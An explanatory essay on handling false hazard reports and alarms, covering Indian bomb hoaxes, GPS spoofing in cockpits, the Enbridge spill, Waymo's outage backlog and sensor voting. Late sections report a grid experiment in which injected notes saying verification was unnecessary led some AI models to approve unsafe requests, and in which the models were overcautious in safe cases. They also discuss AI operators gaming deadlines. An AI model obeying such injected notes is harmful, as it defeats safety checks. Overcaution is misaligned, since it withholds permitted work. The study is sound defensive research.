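Anyone with a phone can send a bomb threat. India's aviation authorities counted 27 hoaxes from August to December 2022, 122 in 2023 and 994 in 2024 up to mid-November, according to News Arena India. Security Today's *Aviation security alarm* reports that 680 of them came in October 2024. Figures by channel in The Week's *2024 saw highest-ever hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation max through X* (2025) add up to 1,019 for the whole year. Senders posted 611 on X, emailed 281 and phoned in 45.

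At first the authorities did not change their response. After about 70 hoaxes, India's Bureau of Civil Aviation Security (BCAS) met airline chiefs and told them to keep following the standard procedure, according to Newswav's *India's aviation safety body says skies absolutely safe*. By then, airlines had diverted flights to Canada and Germany, and fighter jets had escorted others in Britain and Singapore. An Air India flight from Delhi to Chicago landed at a remote Canadian airport, and a Canadian air force plane flew the passengers the rest of the way, according to BBC's *Indian airlines hit by nearly 1,000 hoax bomb threats*.

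The threats affected more than 600 flights. The total cost is hard to establish because it was split among airlines, passengers, airport security and at least three foreign air forces, but a single diversion costs far more than a two-minute train delay.

In October 2024 BCAS allowed members of airports' Bomb Threat Assessment Committees, which decide how seriously to take each threat, to meet by video instead of gathering at the airport. It also issued guidelines for "objective assessment of threat", according to a written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament. The guidelines give the committees factors to weigh.

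India already had assessment committees before the wave, so the change only moved the decision further from a precautionary stop rule and closer to estimating a likelihood ratio. For example, a committee that weighs evidence can treat one anonymous account threatening 30 flights as a single report. If it treated each post as a separate warning, that person could disrupt all 30.

The government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), India's upper house, that nobody had found an actual threat at any airport or on any aircraft in the country. The new test has therefore not been tried on a true warning, which is the case that matters most.

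Even 1,019 hoaxes in a row do not prove that such threats can be ignored. If the threats were independent, the share of real ones could still be as high as about 1 in 340. At that rate, halting on every threat would be worthwhile if losing an aircraft were more than about 340 times as bad as a needless diversion, which it may well be. The threats were not independent, because one person can send dozens, so the record is even weaker evidence that they can be ignored. A better reason for scepticism is that somebody who has hidden a bomb on an aircraft usually has little reason to announce it on X.

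The wave subsided quickly, from 680 threats in October 2024 to 51 in November, according to The Week. Hoaxers may have lost interest once their messages caused fewer diversions, as the equilibrium in the small model of forgers would suggest. Police may also have caught a few prolific senders. They arrested 13 people over hoax threats in 2024, according to a February answer to the Rajya Sabha (2025). Publicity was fading too, and the monthly totals don't show how much each of these factors contributed. In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025) that the committees remained in place at every airport and that BCAS had sent the whole industry advice on handling hoaxes.

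### False terrain warnings in cockpits

An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, and warns the crew to pull up if the aircraft seems about to hit it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, calls satellite positioning crucial to these systems. Jamming blocks the satellite signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, which may make the aircraft miscalculate its position. The system may then warn of a mountain directly ahead when the aircraft is cruising safely over a plain.

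Hunt reports in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* that much of the interference comes from conflict zones, where it is part of electronic warfare. A false terrain warning can therefore be a by-product of an attack on something else. Causing the warning takes the sender no extra effort and often brings no benefit, so, as with honest errors, pilots can't discourage such warnings by ignoring them.

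Interference quickly became common. Spoofing affected a few dozen flights a day in February 2024 and more than 1,100 a day by August, according to analyses cited by The Wall Street Journal (2024). RTÉ reported more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024. In June 2025 the US Federal Aviation Administration put the worldwide average at 900 spoofing reports a day, according to FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S.* By March 2026, more than 700 flights in Gulf air corridors had experienced suspected spoofing.

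Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted far fewer, about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025. But RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), which summarises an *Aviation Week* article, also repeats an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. All these figures count interference, only some of which sets off a terrain warning.

About a quarter of the incidents EASA counted happened during approach to an airport. At cruising altitude, the crew can usually tell that a terrain warning is false because the ground is far below them. On approach the ground is close, so a false warning is much harder to tell from a true one, and the crew has less time to do it.

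A workgroup report published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, found that the warning system may not work properly after spoofing, even once the satellite signal has returned. An aircraft could pass through interference over the Black Sea and get a false warning hours later on approach to an airport with no interference, where the crew would have less reason to suspect spoofing. The affected system might also fail to warn of real terrain.

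Official guidance tells crews to prepare and to check. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) lists terrain warning anomalies among the possible effects, stresses situational awareness and sound decisions, and notes that the aircraft remains fully controllable. RTÉ mentions comparing navigation sources and using receivers that work with several satellite systems.

These checks can fail. RNT Foundation's *“PULL UP, PULL UP!” yet again* explains that spoofing can corrupt the flight management computer, clock, navigation displays and autopilot inputs together, sometimes without alerting the crew. Two displays may therefore agree because both took their position from the same false signal.

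### Are pilots ignoring the warnings?

Many people in aviation fear that false alerts will make pilots less responsive to real ones, but the evidence is thin. The workgroup called the number of false alerts "astounding" and described an "increasing normalization of risk". It considered the damage to terrain warnings the greatest safety concern, because the industry has spent decades reducing accidents in which crews mistakenly fly aircraft into the ground. RNT Foundation warns that pilots can get used to false warnings and ignore real ones, and that lost confidence may delay their reactions.

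These are expert judgements about what is happening or could happen. Neither includes a figure for how often crews disregard warnings, or a comparison of reaction times between crews who have had many false warnings and crews who have had few. Airlines could make that comparison from flight recordings, much as the Philadelphia researchers did with video of nurses.

Recent accidents do not settle the question. An Azerbaijan Airlines flight crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024 after its crew lost GPS and told controllers about "pull up" warnings near Grozny, according to preliminary findings described by KION. Russia's president later acknowledged that air-defence missiles had exploded near the aircraft. A King Air C90 crashed on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026, killing people on board. FlightSafety notes that the US accident investigators' preliminary report mentions GPS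 jamming, but this does not establish that a pilot dismissed a true terrain warning.

It would be reasonable for crews to discount some warnings. A crew at 11,000 metres over the sea has good evidence that it is not about to hit the ground, and a sudden climb could bring it closer to other traffic. But a habit formed at cruising height could carry over to a cloudy approach, where ignoring a true warning could kill everyone on board, while a needless climb uses some fuel and time.

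### Why the responses differed

| | Polish radio-stop | Indian bomb threats | Terrain warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the sender | About $30 once, then almost nothing | Almost nothing | Nothing beyond the cost of interference aimed at others |
| Cost of a needless response | About two minutes of train delay | A search, sometimes a diversion | An unnecessary climb or an abandoned landing |
| Share of warnings that were true | 6% in 2024 | None in 2024 | Unknown |
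| Response | Kept stopping, but restarted sooner | Became more selective | Crews told to cross-check |
| True warnings missed | No known case | No known case | Feared, but not established |

Much of the difference between Poland and India comes from how disruptive a stop is. A railway can tolerate 15 needless halts for each justified one if most last a few minutes. An airline that diverted a long-haul flight for every threat posted on X would soon be unable to run long-haul routes.

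An AI operator could adopt the Polish approach fairly easily, because trains stop before anyone judges whether the signal is genuine. The risk comes at the restart, when someone has to make that judgement. If the signaller and driver know of no danger, they may conclude that the signal was fake even though a colleague further along the line sent it for good reason. An AI operator could make this mistake less likely by contacting every train and signal box within range at once, but it still couldn't reach a track worker whose radio had failed after sending the alarm.

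None of the three cases is a proven exhaustion attack, so they provide little evidence of how operators would respond to one. The senders wanted to cause stops, get attention, or mislead someone else's equipment.

### Counting accidents that did not happen

The benefit of stopping is harder to measure than the delay. According to the earlier NIK audit, radio-stop prevented 58 accidents between 2012 and mid-2017, or about 11 a year. PKBWK counted 70 justified signals in 2023 and 63 in 2024, about six times the earlier annual figure. The two bodies were probably counting different things, rather than recording a sixfold rise in danger, since a signal can be justified even if the trains would have stopped in time without it.

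If all 63 justified signals in 2024 prevented an accident, halting was worthwhile as long as an accident would have done more than about 15 times as much harm as a needless halt. If only one in ten did, the threshold rises to about 160 times. Halting was probably worthwhile in either case, because the needless halts were so short that even a minor collision would exceed both thresholds.

Missed warnings are harder still to count, because most leave no trace. A train can cross a cracked rail many times before the rail gives way. If the driver near Kołobrzeg had carried on and the rail had held, the preceding report might have been recorded as another that needed no action.

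## How long may an operator check before it must stop?

Polish trains stop when they receive a radio signal, and staff then check whether it was justified. This works because the check usually takes only a couple of minutes. Where a halt would do more harm, an operator may prefer to keep the service running while it checks, but a real hazard can then strike before the check is finished.

### Two thresholds instead of one

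Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, leave the patient alone or order a test first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probabilities of disease that separate these options. Below the *testing threshold*, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only when the probability of disease falls between the two.

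Outside that middle zone, no result would change what the doctor does, as de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. If the disease is unlikely enough, even a positive result leaves it too unlikely to treat. *DECIDE-Lab* proves that making a test more accurate adds nothing if the doctor would act the same way after either result.

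The same reasoning works for a halt. Suppose the operator can check a report while trains keep running, and will halt if the check finds damage. As before, K is the loss from a needless halt and L is the loss that a timely halt avoids. Four more quantities describe the check:

- H is its hit rate, the share of real damage it finds.
- F is its false-positive rate, the share of sound bridges it wrongly reports as damaged.
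- C is its cost.
- w is the probability that real damage causes the accident before the result arrives.

The two thresholds, as odds, are then

lower = (F × K + C) ÷ (H × (1 − w) × L − C)

upper = ((1 − F) × K − C) ÷ ((1 − H × (1 − w)) × L + C)

When w is zero, these match the formulas for medical tests in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025). Those formulas treat a test's harm as a fixed amount that every patient bears, sick or well. Waiting is dangerous only if the hazard is real, so that danger lowers the check's effective hit rate instead of adding to its fixed harm.

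In the invented bridge example, K is £100,000 and L is £50 million. A drone inspection costs £2,000, finds 90% of serious damage and wrongly reports damage on 5% of sound bridges. A train crosses every 20 minutes, and if the bridge is damaged, the next train will bring it down. The hazard report arrives at a random moment between trains.

| Length of check | Chance that a train crosses first | Carry on if the odds of damage are below | Halt at once if they are above |
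|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0% | 1 to 6,400 | 1 to 54 |
| 5 minutes | 25% | 1 to 4,800 | 1 to 175 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 1 to 3,200 | 1 to 300 |
| 15 minutes | 75% | 1 to 1,600 | 1 to 420 |
| 18 minutes | 90% | 1 to 640 | 1 to 490 |

At a little over 18 minutes, the thresholds meet at 1 to 500, the bridge's original threshold for halting. That leaves no middle zone, so the operator can only halt or carry on.

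The operator therefore has less time to check when damage is more likely. At odds of 1 to 400, it may check for about 14 minutes, but at 1 to 200 it may take only six. If the drone needs longer than the time allowed, the operator should halt at once. In the world where fakes are common, the photograph left the odds at 1 to 1,000, which justifies a check of up to about 17 minutes but not a halt.

An expensive or inaccurate check can also eliminate the middle zone. Checking is never worthwhile unless C is less than

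(H × (1 − w) − F) × K × L ÷ (K + L)

If the drone gives an instant result, that limit is about £85,000. If F is as high as H × (1 − w), the check is useless. A forger can raise F that far by tampering with the camera feed the operator consults, because a sound bridge will then look damaged too.

Holding trains only during the check is often a better option. A five-minute hold removes the 25% chance that a train arrives before the check is finished. If the hold costs £5,000, it is worth adding to the check when the odds that the hazard is real are above about 1 to 2,250. When such a hold is possible, a full halt without a check makes sense only at odds above about 1 to 57. Running trains slowly during an inspection, as British rules allow for some reports, also reduces the danger.

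De Rooij and colleagues report how doctors' thresholds change with urgency. In one study, doctors decided what to do about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. For stable hospital patients, their choices implied a threshold of 8.2% for testing and 97% for treating without a test. For unstable patients, the thresholds were 0.08% and 23%. Both were zero for unstable patients who might have tuberculous meningitis, meaning the doctors would treat them at once.

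These figures describe what doctors would do, which may not be best. In other studies, doctors who named a treatment threshold directly chose 20% to 50%, while thresholds calculated from the harms were about 2% to 3%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may weigh harm from an unneeded treatment more heavily than harm from withholding a needed one. For the same reason, a controller who gets blamed for delays might demand too much evidence before stopping.

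### Gathering evidence until it is strong enough

An operator often has several checks available. If it will halt only when two independent checks both find damage, the order of the checks doesn't affect what it learns, but Böttcher and Felder show that it affects the cost. Suppose a camera search costs £100 and clears 80% of undamaged bridges, while a drone inspection costs £2,000 and clears 95%. Starting with the camera costs an average of £500 per undamaged bridge, compared with £2,005 when starting with the drone.

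A sensor can supply many readings rather than one. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) gives a method for deciding when to stop collecting them. After each reading, the operator multiplies its running likelihood ratio by that reading's likelihood ratio. It halts if the product is above an upper limit, keeps operating if the product is below a lower limit, and otherwise takes another reading.

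The error rates the owner will accept determine the limits. The upper limit is roughly the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and the lower limit is the miss rate divided by the share of sound bridges correctly cleared. An owner who accepts 1% misses and 5% false alarms gets limits of about 20 and 1/95.

Suppose a strain gauge gives an abnormal reading 60% of the time on a damaged bridge and 20% of the time on a sound one. Each abnormal reading triples the likelihood ratio of damaged to sound, and each normal reading halves it. Starting from 1, three abnormal readings in a row raise the ratio to 27, and the operator halts, while seven normal readings in a row lower it to 1/128, and the operator carries on. A mix of abnormal and normal readings can keep the ratio between the two limits for much longer.

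Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer readings on average, whether or not the hazard is real. But a particular check can take longer than the average, and the test has no time limit. With one reading a minute, the operator could still be undecided when the next train reaches the bridge.

Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, added a deadline whose timing is uncertain. They proved that the two limits should move closer together over time until they meet, so the operator should act on progressively weaker evidence. The drone's thresholds converge on 1 to 500 for a similar reason.

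Frazier and Yu assume that the deadline does not depend on whether the hazard is real. This assumption fails for a bridge that may be damaged, because only a damaged bridge can collapse under the next train. If the bridge is still standing, that is evidence against damage. For example, if a damaged bridge had a one-half probability of falling by now, seeing it still standing halves the odds of damage.

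Their proof also requires the penalty for missing the deadline to be at least half the penalty for a wrong decision. If it is smaller, running out of time can be better than guessing. An owner who scores an AI operator on its wrong verdicts but ignores its unfinished checks would therefore give it an incentive to let the time run out.

A deadline alone gives the operator no reason to finish early. According to *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026), a hard deadline gives equal credit to every decision made before it, which pushes decisions towards the last moment. In one standard problem, the best test never yields a finding before the deadline. If an owner rewards an AI operator only for answering within ten minutes, the operator may learn to take all ten, so the owner should also penalize each minute of delay.

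The operator might also abandon a single slow check. *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation* (Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz, 2025) studies a decision-maker who can abandon a check and get no result from it. If the cost of each check becomes known only once the result is in, time limits on checks don't change the expected total cost. On a railway, the better reason to abandon a slow check is that a train is approaching.

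### Enbridge's ten-minute rule

In March 1991, a pipeline belonging to the Canadian company Enbridge broke at Grand Rapids, Minnesota, and spilled 1.7 million gallons of crude oil. Control-room staff in Edmonton blamed the alarms on instrument error and on *column separation*, a pocket of vapour in the pipe, and kept pumping for more than an hour. Enbridge then required staff to shut down the line, isolate it and investigate if they could not explain an abnormal pressure or flow within ten minutes. Managers believed that even a broken pipe would release a controllable amount of oil in that time.

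This rule failed 19 years later, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012). Enbridge's Line 6B broke near Marshall, Michigan, at 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. Pressure dropped suddenly, a pumping station shut itself down, and software that compares the oil entering and leaving the pipe gave a severe leak alarm. Under Enbridge's procedures, three such signs called for emergency notifications. An analyst attributed the alarm to column separation, and the alarm cleared once the oil stopped moving.

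Staff restarted the line at 4:04 the next morning. Ten minutes later there was almost no pressure beyond the Marshall pumping station, so under the ten-minute limit they should have shut it down. Instead, a shift leader used an unapproved draft procedure that let staff estimate how long the pipe would take to refill and start the ten minutes only after that time had passed. He estimated 20 minutes, but they pumped for about an hour. The line's operator told a colleague that either the line had drained or it was leaking.

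After the analyst called the alarms false, they started the line again at 7:20 and pumped for another half hour. Later that morning, a regional manager saw no need to send someone to walk the line and was willing to allow a third start, because he thought people near a rupture would have noticed and phoned. At 11:17 a gas utility worker phoned to report that oil was getting into a creek, and staff closed the valves within about a minute.

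The two restarts pumped 683,436 gallons into the broken pipe, 81% of the oil that escaped. At their average rate, ten minutes of pumping would have sent about 76,000 gallons into the pipe. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by July 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million. The US pipeline regulator proposed a record fine of $3.7 million, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB*.

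A plausible explanation, column separation, was enough to bypass the deadline. Column separation and a rupture produce similar readings, so operators could hardly distinguish them from the readings alone. They could have told them apart by the terrain, since column separation usually forms on high ground and the land around Marshall is fairly flat.

The analyst also relied on the wrong base rate. He told investigators that column separation accounted for three of five calls in a typical shift, but that figure covered all the lines. On Line 6B, staff had attributed only three alarms to column separation in the previous year, none of them near Marshall.

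The manager's inference from the lack of reports was also weak, because silence is evidence against a hazard only to the extent that a witness's warning would have reached the operator. Residents had been calling the emergency services about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening. Firefighters had searched for a gas leak and found none, and the dispatchers never contacted Enbridge.

Staff had become used to exceeding the ten minutes, and the NTSB compared this with the "culture of deviance" that a researcher found behind the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Enforcing the rule would have meant shutting down the line for some harmless alarms, which probably helps to explain why staff exceeded the limit. That morning, however, the line had already been idle for ten hours as planned, and a few more hours would have done far less harm than the spill.

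A language model can produce a plausible explanation in seconds, so a rule that accepts any explanation would barely constrain an AI operator. The system's owner could require the explanation to predict some reading that a rupture would not produce, and have staff or software check for that reading. Separate software should time the checking and keep counting across restarts, because at Marshall each new attempt gave the staff another ten minutes.

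### When reports have to queue

So far, we have assumed that each check can start immediately. Now suppose a railway has one inspection crew, an inspection takes an hour on average, and reports arrive at random. If inspection lengths also vary at random, in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average time from report to result is 1 ÷ (1 − r) hours, where r is the average number of reports per hour.

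| Reports per hour | Average time from report to result |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 hours |
| 0.8 | 5 hours |
| 0.9 | 10 hours |
| 0.95 | 20 hours |
| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

At 0.9 reports an hour, the crew is still idle a tenth of the time. Delays arise because reports sometimes come close together, and a crew with so little spare time catches up very slowly.

This makes an exhaustion attack cheap. If honest reports arrive at 0.5 an hour, an attacker who adds ten fakes a day raises the average delay from two hours to more than ten. At £10 a fake, the attack costs £100 a day. The fakes only have to be good enough to get an inspection.

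With a ten-hour delay, a train will almost certainly cross the bridge before the crew reports back, so the operator can no longer check first. Halting until the crew arrives also costs more. If a two-hour halt costs £100,000 and the cost rises in proportion to time, a ten-hour halt costs £500,000, and the threshold for halting rises from odds of 1 to 500 to odds of 1 to 100. If a report leaves the odds at 1 to 200, the operator should therefore stop the trains on a quiet day but let them run on a busy one, which is what an attacker who plans to damage a bridge would want.

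### San Francisco loses power

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sent a request for confirmation before crossing. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, a human answered these requests.

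Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but that a surge in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

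The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its account doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so outsiders can't tell how far demand exceeded capacity.

The queueing formula understates this kind of failure because it assumes reports arrive independently. Here a single event produced the requests at once. An earthquake could similarly produce many damage reports at once for a railway that inspects its bridges after every report.

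The requests had a common cause, so one answer could have settled much of the uncertainty behind all of them. Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, though the cars still have to recognise junctions where something else is happening, such as those where police were directing traffic by hand that day. The remedy also creates a reason to forge outage notices, since a false one could make many cars less cautious at once.

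Waiting in a junction was hazardous because a stopped car can block other traffic, including ambulances. Where there was room, pulling over before asking for help would have made a slow answer much less harmful.

After gridlock involving Waymo cars on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked California for statewide standards on autonomous vehicles during emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

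### What to do when nobody is free to check

An operator with a full queue should first remove every check that could not change its decision. Models may need software to enforce this, since most models Chu and Huang tested checked too much. The operator should also group reports that have a common cause or describe the same damage, so that one inspection can check several of them.

The operator should then rank the remaining checks by how much each is worth per hour of the crew's time. Suppose the odds of damage are 1 to 600 given one report, which needs a three-hour inspection, and 1 to 2,000 given another, which needs 15 minutes. If both inspections are as accurate as the drone's and cost the same, the first is worth about £68,000, or £23,000 per hour, and the second about £15,500, or £62,000 per hour. The crew should therefore do the quick one first. This delays the inspection of the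 bridge that is more likely to be damaged by 15 minutes, and the operator can slow trains over that bridge in the meantime.

Each report also needs its own deadline and a default action to take when it passes. The operator should recalculate the default using the actual length of the queue, because an estimate that assumes a one-hour inspection is badly wrong when the crew is ten hours behind. An idle pipeline can stay shut by default, but a power line that supplies a hospital may need more sensitive protection settings instead of a shutdown.

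Spare capacity shortens delays far more than average workloads suggest. At 0.9 reports an hour, adding a second crew cuts the average delay from ten hours to about an hour and a quarter, even though each crew is then idle more than half the time. The second crew protects well against bad luck but less well against an attacker, who could restore the ten-hour delay by spending £240 a day on about 24 more fake reports.

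## Can reports be made harder to fake without silencing honest reporters?

Extra inspection crews help little if an attacker keeps adding fake reports to the queue, so a railway may also try to keep them out. Each of the four main ways to do this also turns away some honest people.

| Remedy | Fakes it stops | Fakes it lets through | Honest reports it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the sender | From outsiders | From insiders and people with stolen credentials | From passers-by, who have no credentials |
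| Require corroboration | From a forger with one channel | From a forger who controls several | From the only person who saw the hazard |
| Penalise false reports | From people the police can catch | From attackers abroad or with good cover | From people unsure of what they saw |
| Refuse to act without confirmation | From a forger who can't fake the confirmation | From a forger who can | From places where nobody can look in time |

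### Knowing who sent the report

Authenticating a sender means checking that a message comes from the person or device named on it. A radio can do this with a secret key that a stranger with a $30 transmitter does not have.

In Poland in 2024, blocking every radio-stop signal from outsiders and unknown senders would have raised the share of signals that were justified from 6% to 28%. Most of the remaining signals would still have been needless, because authentication can't prevent staff from sending unnecessary alarms. It also can't stop a dishonest employee or someone who steals a working radio.

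A railway that listens only to its staff may shut out the people who see a hazard first. Suppose that six of every ten damaged bridges are reported only by the public, and that the railway receives 20 fakes for each of those true reports. At the costs assumed for the invented bridge, halting for all the public's reports on ten damaged bridges avoids losses of £300 million and wastes £12 million. Ignoring those reports would avoid 120 needless halts but leave the railway £288 million worse off. American railroads keep part of this benefit by trying to warn train crews even when a report is not legally "credible".

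Tracing callers is a milder form of authentication. Anyone can still call, but hoaxers know the police may find them later. *Trends in fire false alarms and fire false alarm policies* (Watts, 2022), a Home Office study of England, found that malicious false alarms fell 89%, from about 66,500 in the year to March 2000 to 7,300 in the year to March 2018. Watts lists better call tracing, the disappearance of public phone boxes and plastic covers on alarm buttons among the likely reasons, but did not measure how much each contributed.

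Mistaken calls made in good faith fell by 39% over the same period. Tracing may have deterred some honest callers, but real fires also declined and more control rooms began questioning callers before sending an engine.

A contractor who knows that a weld is defective may fear losing work if the pipeline's owner learns who reported it. A regulator could take the report, confirm that the contractor worked on that stretch, and pass the warning to the operator without the contractor's name. The operator would then know that the report came from someone with relevant knowledge, and the contractor would have to trust only the regulator with their identity.

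### When do three reports count as three?

Suppose a report of damage arrives with probability 0.5 if the hypothetical bridge is damaged and 0.05 if it is intact. The report's likelihood ratio is 10, below the 20 needed to justify a halt. If three people send such reports independently, the operator can multiply the ratios to get 1,000. If one person writes all three, the ratio stays at about 10, because the second and third reports would have followed the first whether or not the bridge was damaged.

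An operator usually can't tell which of these has happened. Suppose reports come by phone, email and a public app. On each channel, one in ten false reports comes from a forger who always uses all three, and the rest are independent. False reports then arrive on all three channels on about one intact night in 200, compared with one in 8,000 if they were all independent. This lowers the combined ratio from 1,000 to about 25, and adding more channels can't raise it above 200 if the forger uses those as well.

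The operator can do better by choosing the second source itself. It could phone the nearest station on a number from its own records, or look through a camera the report did not mention. A forger would have to guess which source the operator would consult and tamper with it in advance.

Requiring a second witness for every report would reject many true ones. A track worker who finds a cracked pier at three in the morning is probably the only person there, so it would be fairer to check the report against a strain gauge or a camera than to require another person to confirm it.

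### Sensors that vote

Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several safeguards fail together for the same reason. Three pressure gauges on the same small pipe will all give wrong readings if the pipe blocks. Safeguards designed separately can also fail together. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently by different people failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three copies of one language model would be even more likely to fail together, because a photograph that fooled one would probably fool the others.

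Industrial plants that must shut down in an emergency often have three sensors for the same danger and stop when any two detect it, which is called *two-out-of-three voting*. The table compares this with other arrangements, assuming that each sensor misses 1% of real hazards and gives a false alarm on 1% of nights without a hazard, that the sensors' errors are independent, and that the invented bridge is damaged on one night in 10,000.

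| The operator halts when | Chance of a needless halt each night | Chance of missing a real hazard | Average loss per 10,000 nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only sensor detects damage | 1% | 1% | £10.5 million |
| Either of two sensors does | 1.99% | 0.01% | £19.9 million |
| Both of two sensors do | 0.01% | 1.99% | £1.1 million |
| Any two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% | £0.3 million |

With two sensors, reducing either needless halts or misses increases the other. Adding a third sensor and halting when two of the three report a hazard reduces both. But if one error in ten affects all three sensors at once, both error rates quadruple to about 0.12%, and the average loss rises to £1.3 million.

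If a system halts when at least two of its three sensors report damage, an attacker must control two of them to force a halt or to prevent a justified one. If it has two sensors and halts only when both report damage, an attacker can prevent a halt by controlling either one. An owner who adds a second sensor to guard against fake alarms, and requires both to agree, may therefore make it easier for an attacker to suppress a real alarm.

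Police in Tucson, Arizona, adopted a voting rule for burglar alarms in September 2003. They responded only if somebody on the premises confirmed that police were needed or if the alarm triggered in more than one zone of the house. A burglar or a dog moving from room to room will meet the second condition. *Police say Tucson alarm policy working* (Security Systems News, 2003) reports that responses to false alarms fell by 48% in just over three months.

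### A grid check with its own evidence

Xia's main experiment tested how much corroboration helps when someone has forged the data. It simulated a local power network with 26 solar installations, whose owners asked to send more power into the network. Too much power would push the voltage above a safe limit. A *gate*, software that can block an action, approved or rejected each request.

The study applies to hazard reports only by analogy, because it concerns the approval of risky actions and its forged data hid a danger, whereas a fake hazard report invents one. The closest railway equivalent is deciding whether to restart trains after a halt, when an attacker may want the bridge to look safe.

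The ordinary gate estimated the voltage from the same readings as the agent that proposed the action, including those from the solar installations. Xia's attacker falsified those readings to lower the estimated voltage while barely changing the results of the standard tests for bad data. Without the attack, this gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests.

| How the gate checked a request | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
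|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence, with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| The same, after asking the solar installations again | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters, to see if they agreed with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters, to recalculate the result, plus a small trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Asking the same source again was almost useless, because the attacker repeated the lie. A safety margin helped only when it was large enough to block every safe request. The independent meters helped much more when the gate used them to recalculate the voltage after the action than when it only checked for disagreement, because a small forgery could fall within the meters' normal error.

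The best gate rejected 22% of safe requests, which is a high rate, but Xia deliberately tested requests close to the limit. The gate rejected only 1% of the safe requests that were between 0.75% and 1% below the limit, so it should seldom reject requests well within it.

Xia also tested the same four meter readings without a veto, combining them with the forged readings in the ordinary estimate. This gate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% when the meters could block a request regardless of the other data. Both gates were set to reject similar numbers of safe requests. An AI operator that blends all its evidence into one credibility score could make a similar mistake.

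Then Xia let the attacker study each gate and adapt. The attacker found that the best gate still relied on the solar installations, but only for their current output, which the gate used to predict how far the voltage would rise. By exaggerating that output, the attacker got 87% of unsafe requests approved. Xia closed this gap by basing the prediction on limits the grid operator had set. Adapted attacks then got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the gate that blended the readings. So a gate with independent meters can still depend on forged data in an overlooked part of its calculation.

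Some errors also affected the independent meters. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three electrical phases, the best gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, compared with 42% for the ordinary gate. The best gate could not do better partly because the meters relied on the same phase records, a common-cause failure that occurred without an attacker.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) shows how easily a test can miss this kind of dependence. A gate for grid commands released no unsafe actions in 500 trials under attack, but the test judged safety using the gate's own network model. When the power lines' real capacity was 20% below the model's figure, the gate accepted 30% of unsafe actions.

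### Do AI agents check for themselves?

Xia also had three Claude models decide on requests, and the models could choose to read the independent meters. With no gate to stop them, they read the meters in 89% to 100% of episodes. In 174 attempts with unsafe requests, forged data alone never led them to break the voltage limit.

A single sentence in the data could undo this. When a note said that verification was not required, Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters, none of them where the largest rise was expected. Opus 5.5 approved none. A gate outside the models blocked all three approvals. A fake hazard report might include a similar note saying that an engineer has already confirmed the damage.

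The models were also more cautious than necessary. In safe cases without an attack, they released 68% to 76% of the power requested, while a simple program that trusted its data released 96% with the gate in place.

In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool, and did so in 93% and 100% of episodes respectively. Making the call compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were the gate's own mistakes. When a model already checks almost every time, improving the gate helps more than enforcing its use. Enforcement still protects the owner if a message persuades the model to skip the check.

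### Making false reports expensive

A fine for every false report would silence people who are unsure. Suppose a passer-by would value having helped at £20 and faces a £100 fine if the bridge turns out to be sound. Calling is worthwhile for them only if the odds of damage are better than 5 to 1. The railway would want the call at much lower odds, since a halt at the invented bridge is justified at odds as low as 1 to 500.

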